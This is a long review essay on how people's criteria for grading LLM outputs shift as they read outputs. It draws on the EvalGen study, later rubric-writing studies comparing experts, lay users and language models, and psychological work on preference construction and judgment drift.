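The hashtag criterion caused more trouble, even though the prompt had ruled out hashtags from the start and every participant had a criterion to enforce this. P7 noticed that some outputs copied a tag such as #justdoit, while others listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". P7 had to rethink the criterion to decide whether an entity taken from a hashtag was acceptable without the #, and P5 had the same doubt.

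P5 decided that if the tweet said "#Nike", then Nike should not appear in the output. P9 wanted Nike in the list, without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same assertion, code that looked for the # character. An output listing "Nike" passed this check, which suited P9 but contradicted P5's grades. More grading couldn't help P5, because EvalGen could only choose among the assertions it had generated, and all of them implemented the criterion wrongly in a similar way. The check was also incomplete for P9, because an output that left Nike out would have passed.

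Shankar and colleagues say this case can be seen as criteria drift, because P5 was able to refine the criterion only after grading several outputs. It is also a case of two people reading the same words differently, as the IBM participants did with "inclusive". The two explanations are compatible because "No hashtags" was ambiguous from the start, but nobody had a reason to notice until an output met one reading and not the other. Some preferences were never part of a written criterion. One participant wanted the model to extract "Nike" and not "Nike Shoes", while another was satisfied with "Nike Shoes".

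### Hesitant grades and mixed ratings

Five participants graded in a questioning tone, with remarks like "I guess" and "sure". This may mean they hadn't settled on a standard, but some qualities are also hard for a person to judge. Several participants said they didn't trust their own grades on things like word count, which a line of code can check exactly.

P8 twice gave an output a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers point out that this may be good practice for labelling data but is bad for choosing assertions, because EvalGen treated the grades as P8's real opinions. It also makes drift harder to study, because P8's standard would look steady from the grades alone. The researchers learned of the change only because P8 was thinking aloud.

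At the end, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I felt like the assertions aligned with my grades" from 1 to 7, where 7 was best.

| Participant | Rating | Listed as changing criteria | Hesitant when grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 6 | No | No |
| P2 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| P3 | 3 | No | No |
| P4 | 4 | No | No |
| P5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| P6 | 3 | Yes | No |
| P7 | 1 | No | Yes |
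| P8 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| P9 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

The ratings average 3.8, just below the middle of the scale. The five people who changed their criteria gave an average of 4.0, and the other four gave an average of 3.5. If drift were the main reason that assertions and grades didn't match, the five should have been less satisfied than the others. The groups are much too small for the difference to mean anything, but the ratings can't be used to measure drift. They also depend on whether GPT-4 wrote a suitable check.

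P7 gave the lowest rating. P7 isn't on the researchers' list of five, although they describe P7's second thoughts about hashtags in their account of drift. Counting P7 would bring the total to six of the nine.

### Could anyone have fixed the criteria in advance?

Shankar and colleagues go much further than these observations, saying that criteria drift implies "it is impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria" before people have judged outputs. They argue this is because some criteria depend on the particular outputs a person has seen. They see this as a problem for methods that adjust LLM judges to match a large set of expert labels, since those methods assume the experts' criteria are already settled.

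Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if participants had graded for an hour or two instead of 40 minutes. Participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and new outputs could always call for further adaptation. The researchers compare this to the courts, where new cases keep testing what a law means. One participant said that people "know a bad output when they see it", which echoes a US Supreme Court justice's opinion in a 1964 obscenity case. The legal scholar Paul Gewirtz has defended that kind of judgment, arguing that judges should feel free to give their best current answer and keep thinking. Shankar and colleagues ask whether checking an evaluation is likewise always a work in progress.

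The study gives good evidence that grading outputs can change people's criteria. Experienced practitioners, working on a fairly simple task, accepted criteria that they then wanted to change, and could point to the outputs that had changed their minds. A few clear cases are enough to show that this happens, and the study has them in the proper nouns and the hashtags. Similarly, teachers often update their grading rubrics to reflect common errors.

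The study can't show how common drift is. Its nine participants had answered a post about the difficulty of trusting automated checks, so they weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample of nine, finding drift in five would be compatible with a true share of about 21% to 86% of practitioners. The researchers identify which participants changed their criteria but don't count the changes or say how many outputs it took to prompt them.

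There was also no comparison group, and people who spent 40 minutes rereading the prompt without grading anything might also have thought of new criteria. Everyone started from GPT-4's suggestions, so someone who accepted a plausible criterion and later relaxed it may have been correcting GPT-4's idea of quality rather than their own. On the other hand, adding a criterion in the middle of grading was difficult, which probably prevented some changes that people would otherwise have made.

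The claim that criteria are impossible to settle before grading is harder to defend. No study of nine people could establish it, so it has to rest on the argument that nobody can foresee every way an output might go wrong. That argument is persuasive for a complete list of criteria, but some individual criteria may not change. A limit of three entities seems unlikely to, for example. But the hashtag rule seemed just as stable before it changed, so it is hard to be confident about which criteria will hold.

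The suggestion that criteria may never settle goes beyond what the study tested. Courts keep reinterpreting laws because unfamiliar cases keep arriving, and by that comparison, criteria would keep changing only if graders kept seeing unfamiliar outputs. A single model running one prompt on similar tweets might show all its common faults within a few hundred outputs. The criteria could then hold until someone changed the model, the prompt or the source of the tweets. Shankar and colleagues tie their argument to new inputs coming in, so they may have meant something close to this more limited claim.

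### Do later studies find the same thing?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the idea that people discover criteria by reading, but give less support to the idea that people keep revising them.

The closest follow-up shares three authors with the original, so it isn't an independent replication. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first gave 12 people with experience of LLM judges a simple chat tool for adjusting a model's scores. Each participant spent 25 minutes on one of four tasks: triaging patients, scoring essays, screening résumés or judging whether products matched a search. They discovered their criteria gradually as they looked at the results, instead of starting with a full rubric. One wondered, "Are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Since the tasks included scoring essays and résumés, people also discover criteria this way when judging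 text that a language model didn't write.

The researchers then built Attune, a tool that compares texts in pairs and derives criteria from the differences. Eight experts in health care, law, education and AI evaluation used it for 35 to 40 minutes each. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. An emergency surgeon added age to a set that already included blood loss, after noticing that losing blood is more dangerous for a child. A teaching assistant added opening hooks and grammatical errors after reading essays in which they seemed to matter. Shankar and colleagues had described similar additions, but these came early. After first inspecting the list of criteria, the experts rarely went back to it.

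That looks like evidence against endless drift, but it has other possible explanations. Attune had already gone through the data and proposed criteria that most of the experts considered exhaustive, which left them less to discover. The experts also kept changing how the criteria affected the scores. One asked the tool to give less weight to the number of relevant examples in an essay and more to persuasive reasoning, which comes close to reinterpreting a criterion. Attune didn't let people edit a criterion's definition, so several tried deleting criteria and adding them again with new definitions. Perhaps they would have revisited the list more often if it had been easier to change.

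The ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* covered a much longer period. A researcher spent 12 weeks with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers and observed 70.8 hours of its work. But the experts worked on the criteria in 90-minute workshops, and they made only minor clarifications after seeing the LLM judge's scores. They made no major changes after talking to the chatbot themselves, either. The study attributes the small edits to the fact that experts couldn't change a criterion and immediately see new scores, which one expert asked to be able to do.

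The developers on the same team let outputs influence their criteria for a different reason. When nearly every reply got a perfect score on a criterion, their technical lead suspected that the criterion wasn't important and tried another that might distinguish the models they were comparing. This makes sense when choosing between two models, but it would be a mistake in a safety check, where a perfect score is the goal.

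Practitioners' accounts also fit the idea that criteria come from experience. One person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues said she didn't know "what good looks like" before releasing a product. The researchers concluded that, within each project, teams now negotiate and readjust what counts as success.

Repeated grading can evidently make people's criteria less precise as well as more precise. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports "evaluation drift" among people who evaluated LLM answers over three rounds. They merged several separate criteria into a few intuitive overall judgments, and they tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. They kept disagreeing even after the researchers simplified the task.

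### Do people give the same grade twice?

A grade can change without the criterion changing, because people are also inconsistent. The EvalGen study had no way to measure this inconsistency, but *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) measured it with a larger group and a longer interval. In that study, 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas, then another seven a median of 23 days later. One human-written idea, from a recent paper in the researcher's field, appeared both times without warning. An AI system generated the other six in each round. Participants scored every idea on eight set dimensions, including originality and clarity, and gave it an overall score from 0 to 10.

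Their scores for the repeated idea were only moderately consistent. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if everyone gave the same score both times, was 0.59. The typical error in a single score was about 1.6 points, so one researcher's score would have to change by more than about 4.4 points out of 10 (1.96 × √2 × 1.585) before anyone could be 95% confident that the researcher's opinion had changed.

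Despite the paper's title, it isn't clear that the scores drifted in any direction. The average rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true change could have been zero. The weight participants gave each dimension in their overall scores didn't change significantly either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people's strictness shifted while their priorities stayed stable. But the model estimated average weights for the whole group, so opposite changes in two researchers' priorities could have cancelled out.

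These results suggest that some of the changed grades in the EvalGen study may have come from ordinary inconsistency. They don't explain the proper-noun case, in which two people stated a new rule and gave a reason for it. The Duke researchers also couldn't have done what P2 and P8 did, because they couldn't add or redefine dimensions.

Grades can also change because the person has learned something about the output. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people through two weeks of everyday chatbot use. Participants rated conversations shortly after they took place, and rated 71 of them again an average of 44 hours later, when an email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. Trust was the only one of the five reported dimensions that changed by a statistically significant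 amount (*p* = 0.045), and the change wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for running five tests.

The participants' explanations are more informative than the test. One participant had passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Her rating fell, but she had presumably wanted a correct answer all along, so her criterion hadn't changed. Another participant's change was more like criteria drift. Answering the same survey questions repeatedly made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, and she began to treat its supportive replies more critically.

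## Do experts, ordinary users and language models write different criteria?

Most of the people in these studies evaluate models for a living, and many judged outputs on subjects they had no special training in. A product team could also get criteria from specialists in the product's field, its future users, or a language model. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria that all three produced before and after reading outputs.

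### Twenty people and five models

The study covered nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts were five registered dietitians, with an average of 12 years' experience, and five licensed teachers of middle or high school mathematics, with an average of eight years. The ten lay users had received help from a dietitian or nutritionist in the first field, or from a tutor or teaching assistant in the second. Only one of the 20 people had ever written evaluation criteria.

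Each field had three scenarios, written as messages to a chatbot. In nutrition, one person asked whether a cinnamon cereal was a good breakfast for managing blood sugar. A woman with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, asked which foods to eat and avoid, and a 230-pound man asked about weight-loss diets. In mathematics, one student wanted a hint for an equation with fractions, another wanted feedback on a wrong solution, and a third wanted help with the quadratic formula.

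In a 90-minute video interview, participants read each message and spent about 10 minutes writing criteria for a good reply. They then read three replies, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and spent about 15 minutes adding or refining criteria. Five language models, all released in 2024 or earlier, did the same with two prompts. The first contained only the message, and the second added the replies and the model's own first criteria.

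### The same message, different criteria

The table paraphrases one criterion from each group for every scenario.

| Scenario | Expert | Lay user | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast cereal | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugars in detail, with their potential impact |
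| Crohn's disease | Give a daily fluid goal in ounces equal to half the person's weight in pounds | Explain what the disease is and what it does | Give clear, actionable advice suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's |
| Weight loss | Leave out specific diets such as keto and intermittent fasting | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
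| Algebra hint | Offer other routes, such as looking for a common denominator straight away | Start from the beginning and show the student where they are | Guide the student without solving the whole problem |
| Feedback on an error | Say that the student went wrong in solving for *t*, by dividing instead of subtracting | Point out anything wrong and ask questions that re-teach it | Use proper notation and step-by-step calculations |
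| Quadratic formula | Include the standard form, *ax*² + *bx* + *c* | Begin with a few sentences introducing quadratic equations | State the formula correctly |

The experts' criteria contain knowledge that the messages don't. A dietitian supplied limits for sugar, fibre and protein, so anyone could check a cereal box against them. The model wrote only "harmful or unsustainable", so the judge has to work out which diets those are. One reply recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, which a dietitian then ruled out by name. A judge that saw nothing wrong with either diet would pass the reply on the model's criterion and fail it on the dietitian's.

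Before reading any replies, dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about asking follow-up questions to learn what the person had left out, since generally correct advice may not suit a particular person's history or tastes. No lay user or model wrote such criteria at that stage.

The lay users wanted advice they could afford and explanations they could follow, often with headings, bullet points or pictures. The models' criteria mostly restated the user's message. For example, "Suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's" only repeats the age, sex and illness she gave in her question.

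Some of this contrast may come from how the researchers presented the task. They told participants that criteria were rules for the information they would expect in a reply, and asked questions such as what specific information the reply should include. This encourages experts to answer the question and turn their answer into a checklist, which is what Szymanski and colleagues say the experts did. The researchers prompted the models for one-sentence statements that a judge could mark true or false, with no interviewer to draw out details.

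The lay users in mathematics were also imperfect stand-ins for the students in the scenarios. All five had a university degree, so their criteria are better evidence of what adults remember wanting from a tutor than of what a 14-year-old wants.

A specific criterion can also be wrong. In the feedback scenario, two cars set off towards each other from cities 120 miles apart, at 40 and 60 miles per hour, and the student began with 40*t* = 60*t*. That equation is wrong because the two distances should add up to 120 miles, which gives *t* = 1.2 hours. The teacher's criterion in the table corrects only the next step. A student who followed it would subtract, get 20*t* = 0, and conclude that the cars met the moment they left. The teacher may have dealt with the first mistake in another criterion, but an LLM judge given only this one would reward poor feedback.

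### What changed after reading the replies

Three of the researchers sorted all the criteria by theme. The next table shows the average number of criteria that each person or model wrote on some of these themes, across the three scenarios in a field, before and after reading the replies.

| Theme | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition: understandable output | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
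| Nutrition: visual formatting | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Nutrition: follow-up questions | 2.6 → 0.6 | 0 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 |
| Nutrition: diet safety | 1.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.2 → 0.2 |
| Mathematics: understandable output | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 0.4 |
| Mathematics: visual formatting | 0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 |
| Mathematics: giving reasons | 5.6 → 4.6 | 5.6 → 5.0 | 5.0 → 4.2 |

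The dietitians' criteria changed most. None of the dietitians had at first written a criterion about whether the reply was understandable, but after reading three replies they averaged 4.2 such criteria each. This is a clear case of people discovering criteria by reading, and the dietitians knew their subject far better than the EvalGen participants knew theirs. There were only five dietitians, though, so they wrote 21 of these criteria in total, and one or two people could have written most of them. The mathematics teachers showed no such change, although they also began to write about layout.

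The fall in criteria about follow-up questions, from 2.6 to 0.6, doesn't show that dietitians stopped caring about such questions, because the second figure counts only criteria that someone added or refined after seeing the replies. A dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions, and was still happy with the wording, would have had nothing to add. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete replies may have narrowed people's attention. That is possible, but the counts would look the same if people had already written all the criteria they wanted about follow-up questions.

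The counts also conflict in part with one of the study's main findings, that lay users emphasized understandability, layout and format more than experts or models did. Before anyone had read a reply, lay users did emphasize layout more, but the models wrote more criteria about understandability than lay users did in both fields. After reading replies, the dietitians wrote more than twice as many criteria about understandability as the lay users. In mathematics, experts and lay users both started with an average of 5.6 criteria about giving reasons, by far the most common theme for each group. The groups differed less in which themes they chose than in what they wrote about them. The evidence for the second difference is the researchers' reading of the criteria and the examples they published.

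### Filling gaps and copying what was there

Experts and lay users often added a criterion because a reply left something out or got something wrong. One dietitian objected to a reply that called a cereal's added sugar "likely high", and wrote that it should say "high" whenever added sugar exceeded 20% of the daily value. Lay users asked for a calorie threshold, or an explanation of which diets help people lose weight and which help them build muscle. The models added no criteria for missing or faulty content, although they were instructed to refine their criteria or create new ones.

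People also wrote criteria that described what they liked in the replies. After reading a reply that began by calling the cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required replies to give their verdict "right away". Another reply listed foods in bullet points, and a bulleted list became a criterion. Teachers who had concentrated on the mathematics started asking for replies to include encouragement after reading some that did.

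The models did this too, sometimes adding a requirement that the experts had set before seeing any replies. Dietitians required the sugar content from the start, while Claude 3.5 Haiku included it only after a reply had mentioned it. The model's criterion named the brand of cereal, so it fits only one case, like the EvalAssist criterion about Vivien Leigh's dress.

Szymanski and colleagues describe this as convergence, because all three groups came to write about features already present in the outputs. They ask how much of it is real criteria drift and how much is overfitting, where people fit their standards to the particular outputs they saw. The counts support convergence on layout in mathematics, which all the groups ended up writing about, but not on understandability in nutrition, where the groups moved apart.

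Even after reading the same replies, models and experts sometimes wanted opposite things:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar. A dietitian wrote that replies should not use the term at all.
- GPT-4o required a step-by-step breakdown of the next steps in solving the equation. A teacher wanted the reply to stop after the first step until the student had done it.

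In the second case, the student had asked for hints that didn't give away the answer, so the teacher's criterion follows the request more closely. The first case is harder to settle because the dietitian presumably thought the term would confuse people, but someone managing their blood sugar may well have seen it before.

### A workflow in stages

Szymanski and colleagues propose that each group should contribute at a different point:

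1. Experts write criteria from the prompt alone, so that professional standards come first and no particular output can influence them.
2. A language model, also working from the prompt alone, writes basic checks that the reply covers everything the user asked for. It can also help people turn vague preferences into statements that a judge can apply.
3. Lay users comment on clarity and layout during usability testing, when they will be reading outputs anyway.
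4. If the budget allows, experts return to look for errors and omissions in the outputs. They should annotate these slowly instead of giving quick scores.

They also advise against forcing every criterion to be precise. Some participants deliberately kept a criterion broad to mark a point that people still needed to discuss.

Nobody has tested this workflow, and the researchers didn't check whether any group's criteria lead to more accurate grades. The first step is sensible, since the dietitians wrote their most distinctive criteria before reading any replies. The case for making the fourth step optional is weaker. The dietitians wrote more criteria about diet safety after reading the replies than before, including the ban on paleo and carb cycling. An expert can't list in advance every bad diet that a chatbot might recommend. If a team can pay for only two hours of a dietitian's time, it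 would probably do better to split them between the prompt and the replies than to use both on the prompt.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, which has the same lead author, describes a chatbot project that worked very differently. The developers drafted the criteria from teaching advice they had found online and judged the result too generic. Their project manager guessed that an LLM judge using this draft would deserve six out of ten, and that experts could raise this to nine. The team then held three workshops with two teaching experts in each. The experts were working from the developers' list by then, and made only the minor edits described earlier.

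The experts also found the task confusing. One had trouble remembering that the LLM was evaluating the chatbot while the experts were evaluating the criteria, and kept thinking about what they would want from the chatbot. Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, to have time to connect them with their own work. A team could fix these problems easily, but the tedium of grading is harder to fix. When the team asked experts to grade outputs with the finished criteria, the work was so tedious that the developers took it over, reasoning that the workshops had taught them how an expert would grade. They may have been right, but these developers had recently judged their own criteria too generic.

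### Do newer models write better rubrics?

The models that Szymanski and colleagues tested are at least two years old, and the researchers deliberately kept the prompts minimal. Either could explain why the models wrote generic criteria. Work from 2026 suggests that newer models still miss much of what people consider important, although better prompts help.

For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences. For each pair, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. LLM judges then tried to pick the preferred response with no rubric, a model-generated rubric or the human-written one. The table gives the accuracy of three of these judges.

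| Judge | No rubric | Model's own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across all seven judges, the human rubric beat the model's by 22 to 28 percentage points. Generating more rubrics for the same instruction, or asking the model to refine its rubric, made little difference.

The criteria missing from the model's rubrics were often ones that the instruction only implied. In one case, someone asked how much they would save with 120,000 over 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured a response that made up a rate of 3%. In another case, someone wanted code that would convert every possible query from one database language to another. The annotators wanted the response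 to admit that this was unrealistic, while the model's criteria covered details like which software library to use.

These figures exaggerate the gap a typical team would see. The researchers selected difficult cases, including many where the worse response was longer or better formatted. That is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The human rubrics also went through several rounds of checking, while the models' did not. Still, the annotators wrote their criteria without reading the responses, and most judges using those criteria were right more than 80% of the time. This is good evidence that people can write useful criteria in advance, even if Shankar and colleagues are right that they can't write a complete list.

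A model writes better criteria when it can see how experts have handled similar cases. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, write rubrics for questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The model's criteria were sound but general, such as recommending a transfer and not playing down the urgency. The physicians' criteria listed the likely complications and what to do about them while waiting. They also penalised advice to perform manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't do on herself.

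When the prompt included physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions, the model missed 41% of physicians' criteria, down from 56%. Its rubrics also became more repetitive. For the woman in labour, it wrote one criterion that rewarded advice to transfer her and another that penalised leaving it out, so the same advice counted twice.

The physicians' rubric for this question is itself inconsistent. It gives seven points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour, but deducts ten for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Researchers who judge machine-written rubrics by their similarity to a rubric like this treat it as more consistent than it is.

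### Testing a rubric by editing the answer

Similar wording is a poor test of whether two rubrics would have the same effect. In October 2026, Skalnes, Price and colleagues tested this more directly in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, using 105 HealthBench questions. They had GPT-5.6-Terra edit each of its own answers as lightly as possible until the answer passed every criterion in a machine-written rubric. They then scored the edited answer against the physicians' rubric. If the two rubrics measure the same things, satisfying one should also raise the score on the other.

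They measured the gain as a share of the physicians' criteria that the original answer had failed. For example, if an answer passes six of the physicians' ten criteria before the edit and seven afterwards, it has gained one of a possible four, or 25%.

The actual gain was lower, at 11% with rubrics written by Anthropic's Opus-5 and statistically indistinguishable from zero with rubrics written by Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Skalnes and colleagues edited answers to pass, one at a time, the machine-written criteria they had failed. For between 82% and 87% of those criteria, passing made no difference to the answer's score with the physicians.

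Editing the answers to fail the machine-written rubrics had a much larger effect, making them fail 55–70% of the physicians' criteria that they had passed. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that machine-written rubrics are more useful for detecting when answers get worse than as targets for improving them. This would mean that practitioners could use the rubrics to check that a new prompt hasn't made answers worse, but couldn't assume that an answer with a perfect score would satisfy a doctor.

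The first half of that advice is less well supported than the second. The model cut answers to 42% of their original length on average to make them fail every criterion in a machine-written rubric. Answers cut that much will probably fail many criteria in any rubric, so some of the 55–70% may reflect the missing text rather than agreement about what matters.

The gains were also weak in the other direction. When the researchers edited answers to satisfy the physicians, scores rose significantly on only one machine-written rubric, Qwen's. Physicians and models seem to agree on the basics, which a good answer already covers, but ask for different things beyond that. Some of the models' extra criteria may be good ones the physicians didn't think of. The experiment can't show how many, because it uses the physicians' rubric only for comparison.

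### How far do experts agree with each other?

The 11% gain would look less disappointing if a second physician's rubric had done no better, but Skalnes and colleagues did not make that comparison. It seems worth making, because two experienced high school teachers in Szymanski and colleagues' study disagreed after reading the same three replies about the quadratic formula. One wrote that a reply should not describe what the discriminant does (it shows how many real solutions there are). The other wanted the reply to include the discriminant's implications.

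In the largest test of this kind, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 cases, with two clinicians working independently on each. The rubrics were for Hyperscribe, a tool that turns a recording of a medical appointment into notes in the patient's record. Canvas Medical, which makes the tool, paid for the work.

A clinician read the transcript and the patient's history, compared three to five versions of the notes, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. An LLM judge scored both notes three times with the rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

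The clinicians already knew which note they preferred, but nearly half of the rubrics they created failed to reproduce that preference reliably (only 3,060 of 5,797 passed). The LLM judge may have caused some of these failures, and others may have occurred because the two notes hardly differed. One clinician complained of having to find "a distinction without meaningful difference".

Shah and colleagues measured agreement by having the judge rank ten notes for the same case with each clinician's rubric. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median tau was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions of Hyperscribe. If ties are ignored, this means that two rubrics put about three quarters of the pairs of notes in the same order, compared with half by chance.

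That is moderate agreement, and the study's design probably raised it. Every rubric had to include one criterion about completeness and another about not repeating what was already in the record, and clinicians could start from a partly completed rubric. Experts who start from a blank page might agree less.

OpenAI's o3 also wrote a rubric for each case, at a cost of about $0.02, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. In the first four versions its rankings agreed with a clinician's less well than another clinician's did, with a tau of 0.34 to 0.44. In the last three versions the order changed:

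| Median agreement (tau) | Versions 1–4 | Versions 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Clinician and o3 | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

Shah and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is that the later notes were much better, with a median score of about 95% instead of 84%, which made them harder to tell apart, so the clinicians' rankings agreed less. The second is that the LLM's rubrics improved. But o3 wrote only one rubric per case, and the researchers used it for all seven versions, so the rubrics didn't change. The later notes may instead have differed in ways that o3's criteria happened to capture. The result supports using cheap LLM-written rubrics to rank notes that are already good, but it doesn't show that o3's criteria match what a clinician would look for in a bad one.

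Experts agree much more when one reviews another's criteria than when each writes their own. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of finance and law questions, a second expert marked each criterion in a finished rubric as "agree" or "disagree", and the two experts agreed 93.9% of the time. This shows that the criteria were reasonable, but it is a much easier test than independent writing, because a reviewer can accept a criterion they would never have thought of and can agree with a whole list without noticing what is missing. A team that wants to know how much its criteria depend on the person it hired would learn more by asking a second expert to write criteria for the same prompt without seeing the first expert's.

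## Is the change learning, or is it bias?

Two experts can write different criteria for the same reply, and one person can grade the same reply differently at different times. Suppose a support manager passes a chatbot's reply about a refund. An hour later, after grading 40 more replies, she rereads it and fails it because it leaves out when the money will arrive. Which grade her team should keep depends on why she changed her mind.

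One explanation for a change in a reviewer's criteria is discovery. She always cared about telling customers when to expect their refund, but couldn't have said so until she had read some replies. Another is construction. She had no opinion about refund dates at first and formed one while reading. The last is distortion. She had a standard but departed from it because of something unrelated to the reply she was judging, such as a run of unusually good replies or the confident opinion of an LLM judge.

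| Explanation | What changed | Which grade to keep | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Her ability to state her standard | The later one | People reach the same criteria whatever order they read the outputs in |
| Construction | The standard itself | Neither is more accurate, so the team has to choose | People who start with different outputs end up with different criteria, and keep them |
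| Distortion | How she applied her standard | The one she gave under more normal conditions | Grades move with recent outputs or opinions, and move back when these change |

### Knowing more than you can say

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't put into words. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

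Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, makes a similar case about university marking. In holistic grading, the marker notices whatever stands out, forms an overall impression of the work, and grades it on that impression. The marker identifies criteria afterwards, when reflecting on the grade and explaining it. Analytic grading instead combines separate scores for preset criteria.

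Sadler argues that many works would get one grade when judged as a whole and a different grade when judged against preset criteria, even if nobody made a mistake, because preset criteria often miss what is special about a particular work. If he is right, a grader whose overall verdict conflicts with her written criteria may have a good reason to change the criteria.

Something like this seems to have happened in the EvalGen study. Participant P9, who graded some outputs before choosing criteria, reported finding "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". Shankar and colleagues also attribute some of the mismatch between grades and assertions to criteria that participants held but had never written down.

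Sadler's article is an argument rather than an experiment, and it concerns academics who have probably marked hundreds of essays in their own field. They have had time to develop a standard they can't fully describe. It is less obvious that people have such a standard for extracting names from tweets, a task the researchers had just given them.

Sadler also excludes work whose quality depends only on meeting known criteria. His example is a technical problem where a solution only has to be correct, efficient and able to handle difficult cases. EvalGen's limit of three entities is a requirement of this kind, so a grader has little left to discover about it.

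Asking people whether they held a standard all along wouldn't settle the matter, because someone who formed an opinion five minutes ago may sincerely feel they always had it.

### Making up your mind while judging

The best-known evidence that people construct their preferences comes from gambling experiments. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets worth about the same on average. One gave a high chance of a small prize, such as a 90% chance of $10, and the other a low chance of a large prize, such as a 10% chance of $90. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one.

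If the participants had already preferred one of the bets, how the researchers asked shouldn't have mattered. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that the method of asking influences the result.

Direct assessment and pairwise comparison are also two ways of asking about the same thing. Construction therefore predicts that some people will score summary A higher when they judge each summary alone, but choose summary B when they see both. A team that uses both methods could check its grades for such reversals. However, construction is more plausible for a summary's style than for its accuracy, because a summary can be wrong about the article, while a bet has no correct price apart from what someone would pay for it.

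Research on labelling data is closer to grading outputs. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) describe how people's idea of a category, such as "spam" or "travel-related", changes as they sort examples to train a model. This change, which the paper calls "concept evolution", can make their labels inconsistent. It closely resembles criteria drift.

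According to the slides for a talk titled *better machine learning through data*, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, 81.7% of their labels stayed the same, so a typical expert changed about 37 labels.

Some of those changes must have been ordinary inconsistency, but an expert who is merely inconsistent should change about as many labels from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". For six of the nine experts, the changes were significantly lopsided on a test of symmetry. To take an invented example, suppose someone changes 36 labels, 27 from "yes" to "no" and 9 the other way. The test statistic is (27 − 9)²/36 = 9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so this person has become stricter.

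This is better evidence of a real shift than the Duke University study of research ideas, where the average score didn't change significantly. But it can't show whether the experts discovered what they meant by the category, gave it a new meaning, or were influenced by something else during the four weeks.

Some people who change their labels may have forgotten what they decided the first time. In a keynote talk, Amershi (2016) reported that people labelled more consistently when they could organise examples into groups, and attributed this partly to better recall of earlier decisions. If forgetting explains a change, the new label may be no better than the old one.

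### How the other outputs affect a grade

People who mark exams have long worried about two kinds of distortion. An average essay can look better after several poor ones than after several good ones, which is an order effect. A marker can also become stricter or more lenient over days of marking, which is called rater drift. To detect drift, exam boards mix essays with agreed scores in with the others.

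*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments on this kind of distortion. In one, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and said whether each was blue. For about half of the students, the share of dots from the blue end of the range fell from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these students began to call some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The other students continued to see blue dots half the time, and their judgments didn't change.

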